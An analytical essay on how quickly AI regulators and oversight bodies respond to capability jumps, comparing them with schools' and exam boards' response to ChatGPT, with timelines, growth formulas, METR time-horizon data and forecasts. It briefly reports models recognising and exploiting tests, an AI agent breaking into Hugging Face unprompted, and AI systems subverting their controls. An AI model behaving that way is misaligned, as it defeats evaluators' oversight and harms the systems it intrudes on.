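AI oversight also has the advantage of specialist staff, but their small number limits this advantage. The EU's AI Office was set up to deal with AI, whereas Ofqual's main job was exams. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had only 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Ofqual had 343 permanent employees. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least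 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Overseers can also get advance notice, which no school had in 2022. The useful measure is warning time, the time between when an institution learns of a capability and when the public gets it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), leading developers have voluntarily agreed to let America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

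Thirty days is enough to run tests and perhaps to ask a company to wait, but not to write a rule, since the design work alone took at least 168 days in each of the three education cases with usable dates. Overseers also may not get the notice. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without anyone telling it to. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

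Higher stakes should also make institutions act faster, as they did in March 2020, when ministers cancelled England's exams in an afternoon. A dangerous AI model might prompt a similarly quick response if somebody in power can see the danger. In Soares's article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged Brussels to use its new powers, warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

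Most of these advantages shorten parts of the delay that were already short. Specialists and advance notice reduce the time it takes to notice a problem, but noticing was not what delayed New York's schools. Having few developers to deal with should shorten delivery considerably. Only the stakes directly affect how long it takes to decide, which took up most of the time in all three education cases.

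### Why it could be slower, or cost more

Schools and universities could always return to supervised exams. AI overseers have no method they trust as much, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and, according to Bengio and colleagues, exploit loopholes in the tests.

Keeping a model off the market is the nearest equivalent to the exam hall. Like New York's block, it can be quick because it takes little design. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But a halt only postpones the question of how to tell when the model is safe enough to release.

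Coordination between countries is also harder for AI oversight than for education. An English exam board doesn't need anything from a foreign government, whereas the EU's rules fall mainly on American companies. Soares reports that Trump warned the bloc would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. Coordination within the EU has been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its contact point for the AI Act.

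Lobbying can affect what a rule says more than when it arrives. Trump was due to sign a broader version of his order on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower one twelve days later, with no licensing or clearance requirement. Twelve days would barely change a measured reaction time, which is a good reason to read the document as well as its date. Pressure can also lead to restrictions, as in New York, where pressure from parents led to the moratorium.

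Harm can also occur before a rule against it applies. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared there. The EU's ban on AI systems that produce such material applied from 2 December, 305 to 335 days later, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission could investigate before then only because an older law, the Digital Services Act, already covered the platform.

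Early harm makes a delay in oversight more damaging, not longer. A late coursework rule makes grades somewhat less fair each year until it arrives, while a late rule on a model that can help with a biological attack might be useless. Liu relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects and hard to control once they are plain. Educators could more or less rely on learning from experience, but it isn't obvious that AI overseers can.

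### What the overseers did after ChatGPT

AI overseers have reaction times of their own, so predictions need not rely entirely on the analogy with education. The five stages apply to overseers with two adjustments. Delivery (stage 4) means the overseer has people and tools checking developers' models, and redesign (stage 5) means developers release models through a changed process.

| Body | Event | Date | Day | Stage |
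|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | 30 March 2023 | 120 | 3 |
| | ChatGPT returns to Italy | 28 April 2023 | 149 | 3 lifted |
| United Kingdom | Government announces an AI taskforce | 24 April 2023 | 145 | 1 at the latest |
| | AI Safety Institute launches | 2 November 2023 | 337 | No new stage |
| | Institute publishes test results for five models | May 2024 | 518–548 | 4 |
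| European Union | Negotiators agree on the AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 374 | No new stage |
| | Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | No new stage |
| | Code of practice for general-purpose models | 10 July 2025 | 953 | 2 |
| | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Arguably 3 |
| | Commission can investigate and fine developers | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 3 |
| | AI Office sends its first formal information requests | 24 August 2026 | 1,363 | 4 |
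| California | Frontier AI law takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1,128 | 3 |
| US Congress | Senators question Sam Altman at a hearing | 16 May 2023 | 167 | Arguably 1 |
| | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | 1,331 | No new stage |
| | Main frontier AI bills still not law | 4 December 2026 | More than 1,465 | 3 not reached |

Italy acted quickly for much the same reasons as England's exam boards. It had a suitable law, the EU's data protection regulation, and one authority with the power to apply it in an emergency. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country in response, then restored it 29 days after the order with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for users to object to their data being used in training. The authority did better than New York's schools, which ended their block having achieved little. But the order dealt with privacy, and the full investigation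 ran until December 2024.

The British institute published test results about a year after it was announced, which is fast for a new public body. It could do so because it didn't wait for a law, but it began with no power to demand a model from anyone. The EU secured the legal powers first and is still hiring the people to use them.

The EU's case is the most informative about the causes of delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the EU scrambling to change it to deal with generative models. Negotiators reached agreement on day 374, and formal adoption took another 236 days. The law then delayed its rules for general-purpose models by a year, and the Commission's power to enforce them by another year.

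Those two waiting years make up more than half of the 1,341 days. The EU decided fairly quickly and then gave everyone a long time to prepare, while Ohio and England's Office for Students spent most of their time deciding. This difference weakens the claim that overseers are slow for the same reasons as schools, and it is a reason not to read much into similar totals.

Coders could also disagree about the EU's date for a binding rule. When the rules began to apply in August 2025, people could sue AI providers under the new law, but the AI Office would only start enforcing it later (The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025)). Stage 3 requires that the institution itself can act on a breach, so the later date, day 1,341, is the better answer.

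The 2026 amendments to the AI Act show that a deadline can make legislators act quickly but cannot guarantee that rules take effect on time. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). That is quick for an EU law. Legislators had a reason to hurry, since the high-risk rules they wanted to postpone were due to apply six days after that date. They delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to December 2027.

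The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect on schedule, apparently because the Commission could use them immediately, while the high-risk rules depend on technical standards and testing bodies that weren't ready. Three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, with extra ones for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

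Congress looks more like the education cases, because it has bills drafted but has been stuck on deciding whether to pass them. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress also had state laws to work from. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares one federal draft with frontier AI laws in California and New York and finds only a few notable differences, such as a revenue threshold for the developers it covers.

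Congress was delayed by disagreement over what to do, especially over whether a federal law should override state laws. Bullock thought that draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. The three main bills now under consideration would all leave stronger state laws in place.

Some of the opposition is to regulation itself. On 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A legislature that has decided not to regulate isn't late, just as South Australia wasn't late when it declined to block ChatGPT. Congress is right-censored at day 1,465 either way, but part of that time reflects a refusal to regulate rather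 than slowness.

The four or five overseers in the table are a poor sample, because they include Italy, which is famous for acting first, and Congress, which is well known for being slow, but leave out most of the world's data protection authorities and legislatures. Still, their record supports part of the argument. Bodies that could apply an old rule took about four months, while those that needed a new one took at least three years, and education shows the same split.

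### Whether a larger jump speeds things up

Mythos is a test of the claim that a larger jump won't remove the causes of delay. The table shows how long after ChatGPT and after Mythos American responses came. The times for Mythos are ranges because the count could start on any day in April 2026.

| Response | Days after ChatGPT | Days after Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on pre-release access | 1,280 | 33–62 |
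| FRONTIER Act introduced | 1,331 | 84–113 |
| Federal frontier AI law | More than 1,465 | More than 218–247 |

The administration changed course within about two months of Mythos, much faster than it had ever acted before and in the opposite direction. President Biden had ordered developers of powerful models to report to the government in October 2023, and Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The trade site PPC Land (2026) points out that the June 2026 order, issued 498 days after the revocation, closely resembles the old requirement except that it is voluntary. New York's schools followed a similar path.

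The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). In October, Trump set up a task force on advanced AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say a bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, America's release process has arguably changed (stage 5) without Congress passing a law.

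This is more like England in March 2020 than the response to ChatGPT. When leaders see a danger, they can decide in weeks, use powers they already hold and set deadlines, but what they decide may be voluntary or last only until the next president. Europe was quick in the same limited way. The Commission had secured access to Mythos by 1 June, but its power to fine did not start any earlier after the break-in at Hugging Face, because that would have required amending the law.

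A larger jump may leave only some of the causes of delay in place. A frightening enough jump can remove indecision, at least in the executive branch, but it does little to speed up legislation, standard-setting or recruitment. After a jump that leaders recognise as dangerous, oversight bodies will probably issue statements, requests and emergency orders within weeks or months, but new binding rules and the capacity to enforce them will take years unless somebody prepared them beforehand. If leaders don't recognise the danger, education's longer delays are the better guide.

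### Whether institutions will have time

People who study AI disagree about whether delays like these will matter much. The education record is relevant to several of their positions, but usually to only part of each.

Bengio and colleagues, who described the evidence dilemma, note that most risk management is still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Governance was also slow in education, but there is less reason to blame missing evidence there, since early proof of what ChatGPT could do to coursework did not bring quick reform. Better evidence would help AI overseers, but probably no more than it helped Ofqual.

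*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most urgent case for early preparation. It argues that once AI can do most research itself, it could compress about a century of technological progress into a decade. New weapons, new ways to seize power and other problems would then come in quick succession, while human institutions would still work at roughly human speed. A four-year delay would then span about forty years of progress at today's rate.

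We can't tell from education whether such an explosion will happen, but its record lends support to the assumption about institutions, because most of them got no faster while AI improved enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope that AI will help people make decisions faster, but the record contains little evidence on this. Illinois officials drafted guidance with ChatGPT and it still came out late, but that is one anecdote, and drafting was never the slowest part.

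Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about how much time institutions will have. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing a method from its spread through the economy, and argue that the spread takes decades where safety is at stake. Electric power existed for a long time before manufacturers reorganised their factories around it. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions can adjust as its effects appear.

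In education, the schools fit this view well, since training and redesign took them years, but the students, who took up ChatGPT within a day, don't fit it at all. A cautious hospital slows the risk along with the benefit, whereas the schools' slowness gave no protection because students needed nobody's permission to use ChatGPT.

For any particular danger, it matters who has to approve the use of AI. Cautious organisations have to adopt AI before it can control a power station or prescribe drugs, and slow diffusion there probably gives overseers more time. A criminal who uses AI to break into computers needs no institution's approval, just as a student needs none to write an essay with ChatGPT. The same is true, in a way, of a developer that runs a powerful model inside its own company before releasing it, because no outside organisation has to adopt anything first. These are among the cases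 that worry frontier AI overseers most, and students' use of ChatGPT for essays is a better precedent for them than the slow adoption of the electric motor.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They regard institutions as a source of stability that still needs serious reform, and they want much more attention to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm that gets past other defences.

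Exams in England are a good example of what Kapoor and colleagues mean by stability, since the country's earlier move away from coursework protected its grades better than any policy written after ChatGPT. The coursework that remained shows the need for reform just as clearly. But the slow organisations they describe as a bottleneck delay the reforms and resilience they recommend, as well as the benefits and some of the harms of AI.

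Their doubts about how soon AI could automate research also matter here, because this is where they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse. They see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, partly to get early warning if AI begins to speed up its own development.

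## How to calculate what a delay means when capabilities keep growing

A delay does more damage if the institution had no notice, or if AI improves quickly while the institution is still responding. Two short formulas cover these two factors separately. The second gives some absurdly large results for delays as long as education's, so its results need careful interpretation.

### Time without protection

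*U* = max(0, *L* − *W*)

*U* is the unprotected time, when the public has a capability but the institution's response is not yet in place. *L* is the time the institution takes to reach the stage needed, counted from the day it learns of the capability, or from the public release if it had no notice. *W* is the warning time, which is how long before the release the institution learned of the capability. All three must be in the same unit. The "max" sets *U* to zero when *L* − *W* is negative, which happens when the institution finishes before the release.

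Schools had no warning of ChatGPT, so *W* was zero and *U* equalled *L*. Altman recalled that GPT-4 finished training 195 to 225 days before its release. If OpenAI had told England's exam boards then, and they had issued their first guidance in 118 days, as they did after ChatGPT, *U* would have been zero. The boards and Ofqual had still not redesigned A level coursework after 1,461 days. Even with the same notice, a delay that long would have made *U* at least 1,236 days.

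The choice of stage therefore usually matters more than the subtraction. The formula also treats protection as all or nothing and doesn't measure how much harm occurs per day.

American developers may now give the government 30 days' notice before a release. That would leave 88 unprotected days if the response takes 118 days, and 1,311 if it takes 1,341. Both figures assume officials start work when they get the notice. If they wait for the release, the notice saves no time.

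### Growth during the delay

*g* = 2^(*L*/*D*)

*D* is the doubling time, or how long a chosen measure of AI capability takes to double. The measure therefore doubles *L*/*D* times during the delay, *L*, and *g* is the factor by which it has grown by the end. If *D* is four months and *L* is a year, the measure doubles three times and *g* is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

This formula leaves out warning time. A regulator that learns about a model a month early can start a month early, which shortens *U*, but developers also keep improving their models during that month.

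### The time horizon

The usual measure for *D* is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

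Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task and *t* is the time a person needs for it. A more able model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*). In an invented example with *t* in minutes, *α* = 4.14 and *β* = 0.6 give a horizon of about two hours. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon would be only about 24 minutes.

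The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

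### How fast it has been doubling

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration depends on which years and tasks go into the calculation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times, in days, for the original set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228.

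| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196, using original estimates for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. An earlier estimate put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is shorter than the 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the latest update, which uses harder tasks. We can be fairly confident that growth since 2024 has been much faster than before, but less confident that it sped up again during 2026.

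The horizon itself is harder to estimate. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The formula uses only the doubling time, so these errors affect it less, though even a 10% change makes a large difference over a long delay.

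### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are unlike A level history coursework. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. The people METR timed had about five years' experience on average but didn't know the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who has worked on the code for years.

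Work that calls for judgment is improving less evenly. METR's latest update included some open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

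Data from real work point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. Their horizon on these tasks is therefore roughly two to four hours, far below the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's new tasks with checkable answers.

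Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability. For September 2026, an extrapolation of METR's chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. The horizon on OpenAI's own work was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolation. Naam compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation, not with METR's direct measurements, and real research may include tasks that nobody could finish in the time. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep the seven-month doubling time as a second case.

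A horizon ten times as long does not mean a model is ten times as capable, either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. If so, a *g* of 100 means that the horizon is 100 times as long, but nobody can say how many times more capable the model is.

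### Three delays from education

Each delay in this table starts at ChatGPT's release. The exam boards' revised guidance is dated 147 days later, a count found guidance in half the American states after 33 months, and Ofqual's promise of proposals on A level coursework came after 1,449 days.

| Delay | Doublings, *D* = 3.6 months | Growth | Doublings, *D* = 7 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
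| 147 days (4.8 months) | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| 33 months | 9.2 | 575 times | 4.7 | 26 times |
| 1,449 days (47.5 months) | 13.2 | 9,400 times | 6.8 | 110 times |

In the first row, 4.8 ÷ 3.6 gives 1.33 doublings, and 2 to the power of 1.33 is about 2.5. None of the three dates is ideal. The boards first published guidance on day 118, which lowers the growth to 2.1 and 1.5 times. Half the states had probably published guidance by about 26 months, which lowers the growth from 575 times to about 150. The last row ends with a promise, so its growth figures are too low for redesigned coursework.

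At the faster pace, an institution has about 110 days to act before the horizon doubles. The International Baccalaureate met that deadline with its first public position, on day 89, but England's exam boards missed it by eight days.

### How to read the large numbers

The factor of 9,400 is not a forecast of what AI will do in the next four years. Multiplying a 27-hour horizon by 9,400 gives about 254,000 hours, or 127 years of full-time work. METR has no tasks that long, and a fair test of one is hard to imagine. The task would have to be a single piece of work, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

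The number is also very sensitive to its inputs. Using 47.6 months instead of 47.5 raises it to about 9,600. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4 lowers it to about 3,800, but lowers the growth over 147 days only from 2.5 times to 2.3 times. The formula is therefore reasonably reliable for a delay of a few months but nearly useless for predicting an exact multiple over four years.

A constant doubling time doesn't describe the past four years either, because the pace varied. METR's revised estimate of the time horizon for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, is 3.5 minutes. The horizon grew from there to 27 hours in about 44 months, which is a factor of about 460 and an average doubling time of five months. For the same period, the formula gives a factor of about 4,800 at the faster pace and 78 at the slower one. The measured factor falls between the two and is the best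 available check on the formula, though it is rough too because the two measurements use different tasks.

Even with a 26-fold increase, a rule designed for the system that prompted it will apply to a very different one. When the exam boards wrote their guidance, a student had to paste a question into a chat window. By the time Ofqual promised its proposals, browser agents could work through an online course and smart glasses could read an exam paper.

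How much capability growth matters for a rule depends on what the rule assumed AI could not do. The Durham essays already earned a First in 2022, so for short essays the damage came with the first release. Later growth does more harm to rules that relied on a weakness AI still had, such as advice to look for invented references.

An institution can also face less growth than its total delay implies if it updates its assumptions late. Ohio's districts had until day 1,309 to adopt an AI policy, a delay that implies growth of about 3,900 times at the faster pace. But the state published its model policy 183 days before that deadline. If the drafters took account of AI as it stood then, the relevant growth is 3.2 times at the faster pace and 1.8 times at the slower one. The 3,900 figure still applies if they were picturing the ChatGPT of 2022.

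### Whether a bigger jump shortens the delay

So far *L* has come from education's response to ChatGPT, but an institution may respond differently to a larger jump. It might act sooner because the jump draws more attention, or take longer because more of its rules and processes need redesigning.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and may not speed up when AI progress does. But fast progress could prompt policymakers to make reforms, or rush them into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The paper also describes an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Faster research widens this gap when it produces more work to review and raises the stakes of each decision, but AI tools that help with the reviewing could narrow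 it.

The two hypotheses mostly concern different parts of the delay, so both can be right. Alarm can shorten the time spent deciding, as it did in March 2020, while extra redesign lengthens the work that follows. The total delay falls only if alarm saves more days than redesign adds.

Suppose a shock cuts the deciding time to 60 days. Ohio, which took 951 days to decide, would save 891, and its 358 days of designing and delivering would have to grow to about three and a half times their length to cancel the saving. The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act on day 374, so the EU would save only 314 days, and the remaining 967 would have to grow by only about a third to cancel that. On these figures, a frightening jump in capabilities helps most where indecision caused the delay, and may not help at all where legislators decide promptly and then allow years for preparation.

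Nobody has tested this properly. Researchers would need to measure the size of several different jumps and follow the same institution to the same stage after each one. The time horizon is a poor measure of size, for the reasons Lewis gives. A better measure would be the share of an institution's tasks that AI can newly do, because an exam board could measure it by testing AI on last year's papers.

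### Three scenarios

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The table combines these three paths with different delays before a new, enforceable rule for AI developers (stage 3). The delays are judgments informed by the record since 2022. The warning time is zero to one month in every case.

| Scenario | Doubling time (months) | Delay (months) | Unprotected time (months) | Growth |
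|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows and no event alarms leaders | 7–12 | 36–48 | 35–48 | 8–120 times |
| Recent pace continues, with some alarm | 3.6–5 | 24–42 | 23–42 | 30–3,300 times |
| Progress accelerates and leaders see the danger | 1.8–3.6 | 8–24 | 7–24 | 5–10,000 times |

Limits on spending are one reason to expect growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, estimates that growth has risen from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold recently, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributes much of the acceleration to developers' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can't keep multiplying that spending so fast once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budget, so the analysis forecasts slower growth starting in 2026 or 2027.

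AI's help with AI research could have the opposite effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. They now expect AI to start outperforming the best human research teams at AI research in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 1.8 months in the table is half of 3.6, and it may count some of the speed-up twice because the latest doubling time could already include it.

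The delays of 36 to 48 months in the first row are close to how long new binding rules took after ChatGPT. The delays in the second row are somewhat shorter because legislators now have draft bills and specialist agencies to work with. The eight-month delay in the third row matches the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which took 250 days from proposal to law.

An institution that acts faster can still fall further behind if capabilities are growing more quickly. An overseer that took eight months while the horizon doubled every 1.8 months would face growth of about 22 times, compared with eight times for one that took three years while the horizon doubled every 12 months. The table omits the worst combination, in which progress is rapid and leaders fail to recognise it as dangerous. A three-year delay would then mean growth of at least 1,000 times, beyond which the formula is no longer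 informative.

If the doubling time changes during the delay, the total growth depends on the sum of the doublings in each period. A year of doubling every 3.6 months followed by a year of doubling every seven months gives 3.3 + 1.7 = 5 doublings, or growth of about 33 times. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months would give growth of about 100 times.

### Writing a forecast that someone can score

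A scorable forecast needs an event, a stage, a deadline, a probability and a statement of what would count against it. "Oversight will lag behind AI" isn't much of a forecast because it can hardly turn out wrong.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what METR's longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median but comes from new and harder tasks. Whether she was right depends on whether those tasks count, so a forecaster should specify in advance which version of the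 measure the forecast refers to.

The same approach works for institutions. The probability below is a judgment, and the example is meant to show that two people could agree on the result.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Before the end of 2028, the official AI testing bodies of Britain and the United States both publicly report that a newly announced model creates a severe risk that earlier models did not |
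| Start date | Day the developer releases or announces the model, whichever comes first |
| Stage | 3: a new EU or US federal law addressing that risk binds AI developers, and an authority can penalise a breach |
| Deadline | 365 days after the start date |
| Probability | 10% |
| Counts against the forecast's reasoning | Such a law is in force by the deadline |
| Does not count | A bill, a voluntary agreement, an executive order or the use of an older law |

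If no such event occurs by the end of 2028, the forecast is void. An institution that hasn't acted by the deadline counts as a miss, so slow institutions stay in the results.

The 10% forecast is based on what happened after ChatGPT, when neither the EU nor Congress had an enforceable new law within 1,095 days, let alone 365. The EU's quick amendments show that a law within a year is possible, which is why the forecast isn't lower. Forecasts for other stages should accompany it, since the argument is that some responses come quickly. For the same event, reasonable forecasts would be 90% for an official statement or emergency measure within 90 days and 50% for the new law within 1,095 days.

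The Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², is a simple way to mark the results. Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the law came into force in time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the law does not come into force in time and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A single fast law would not refute the 10% forecast, because events with a 10% chance do happen. But if three out of ten capability jumps led to a law within a year, a forecaster who had said 10% each time would have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than someone who had always said 50%. It would then be hard to argue that the delays after ChatGPT were a good guide to the next jump.

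## How to choose oversight measures that fit the delays

An overseer that expects to be slow can try to learn about a new capability earlier, respond to it faster, or get developers to slow down. The most helpful option depends on what causes the delay. Another month's notice could help an agency that has already decided what to do, but it would hardly have helped New York City's schools, which spent most of their delay deciding.

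### Longer warning

Evaluators who test a finished model before its release can give an overseer a few weeks' notice. Evaluators who work inside the company can give more, because they see the model during training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work alongside a bank's staff in this way.

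Either kind of access helps an overseer notice a problem sooner, though noticing was rarely the slow part in education. It should help more in AI oversight, where outsiders can't find a dangerous capability as easily as a teacher could test ChatGPT on last year's exam question. But it gives outsiders little notice if the evaluators can't pass on what they find, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence in METR's October assessment.

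Governments can also ask companies to report what their models do inside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping these reports confidential and perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. Useful things to report include how far companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, how they divide their computing power, and how often AI systems subvert their controls. A government could use industry totals to see that research is speeding up, but they would be little help in deciding whether to stop a particular model.

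A developer also can't report an incident before it knows it was involved, so victims need somewhere to report too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Under a rule that covered only developers, the government would have learned of the break-in after Hugging Face did.

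### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner has described a longer kind of warning, the adaptation buffer, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

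*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner concludes that a government can't keep a given level of AI capability from criminals indefinitely without ever more intrusive controls, but it can use the time before they get it to prepare. For cyberattacks, that could mean training the operators of power grids, building defensive tools with the newest models, and planning how to recover. Developers can lengthen this time by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping their strongest models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biological weapons.

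Warning time ends when the public gets a capability in any form, but a buffer can continue after a company starts selling access with safeguards. Cryptographers may now be in such a buffer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

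Institutions can easily waste a buffer, as schools did before ChatGPT, so they need somebody whose job is to use it. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers 902 days before it released ChatGPT, and schools did next to nothing with the time. GPT-3 was weaker, so nobody could have tested the exact problem in 2020, but an exam board could have planned for a tool that wrote passable essays.

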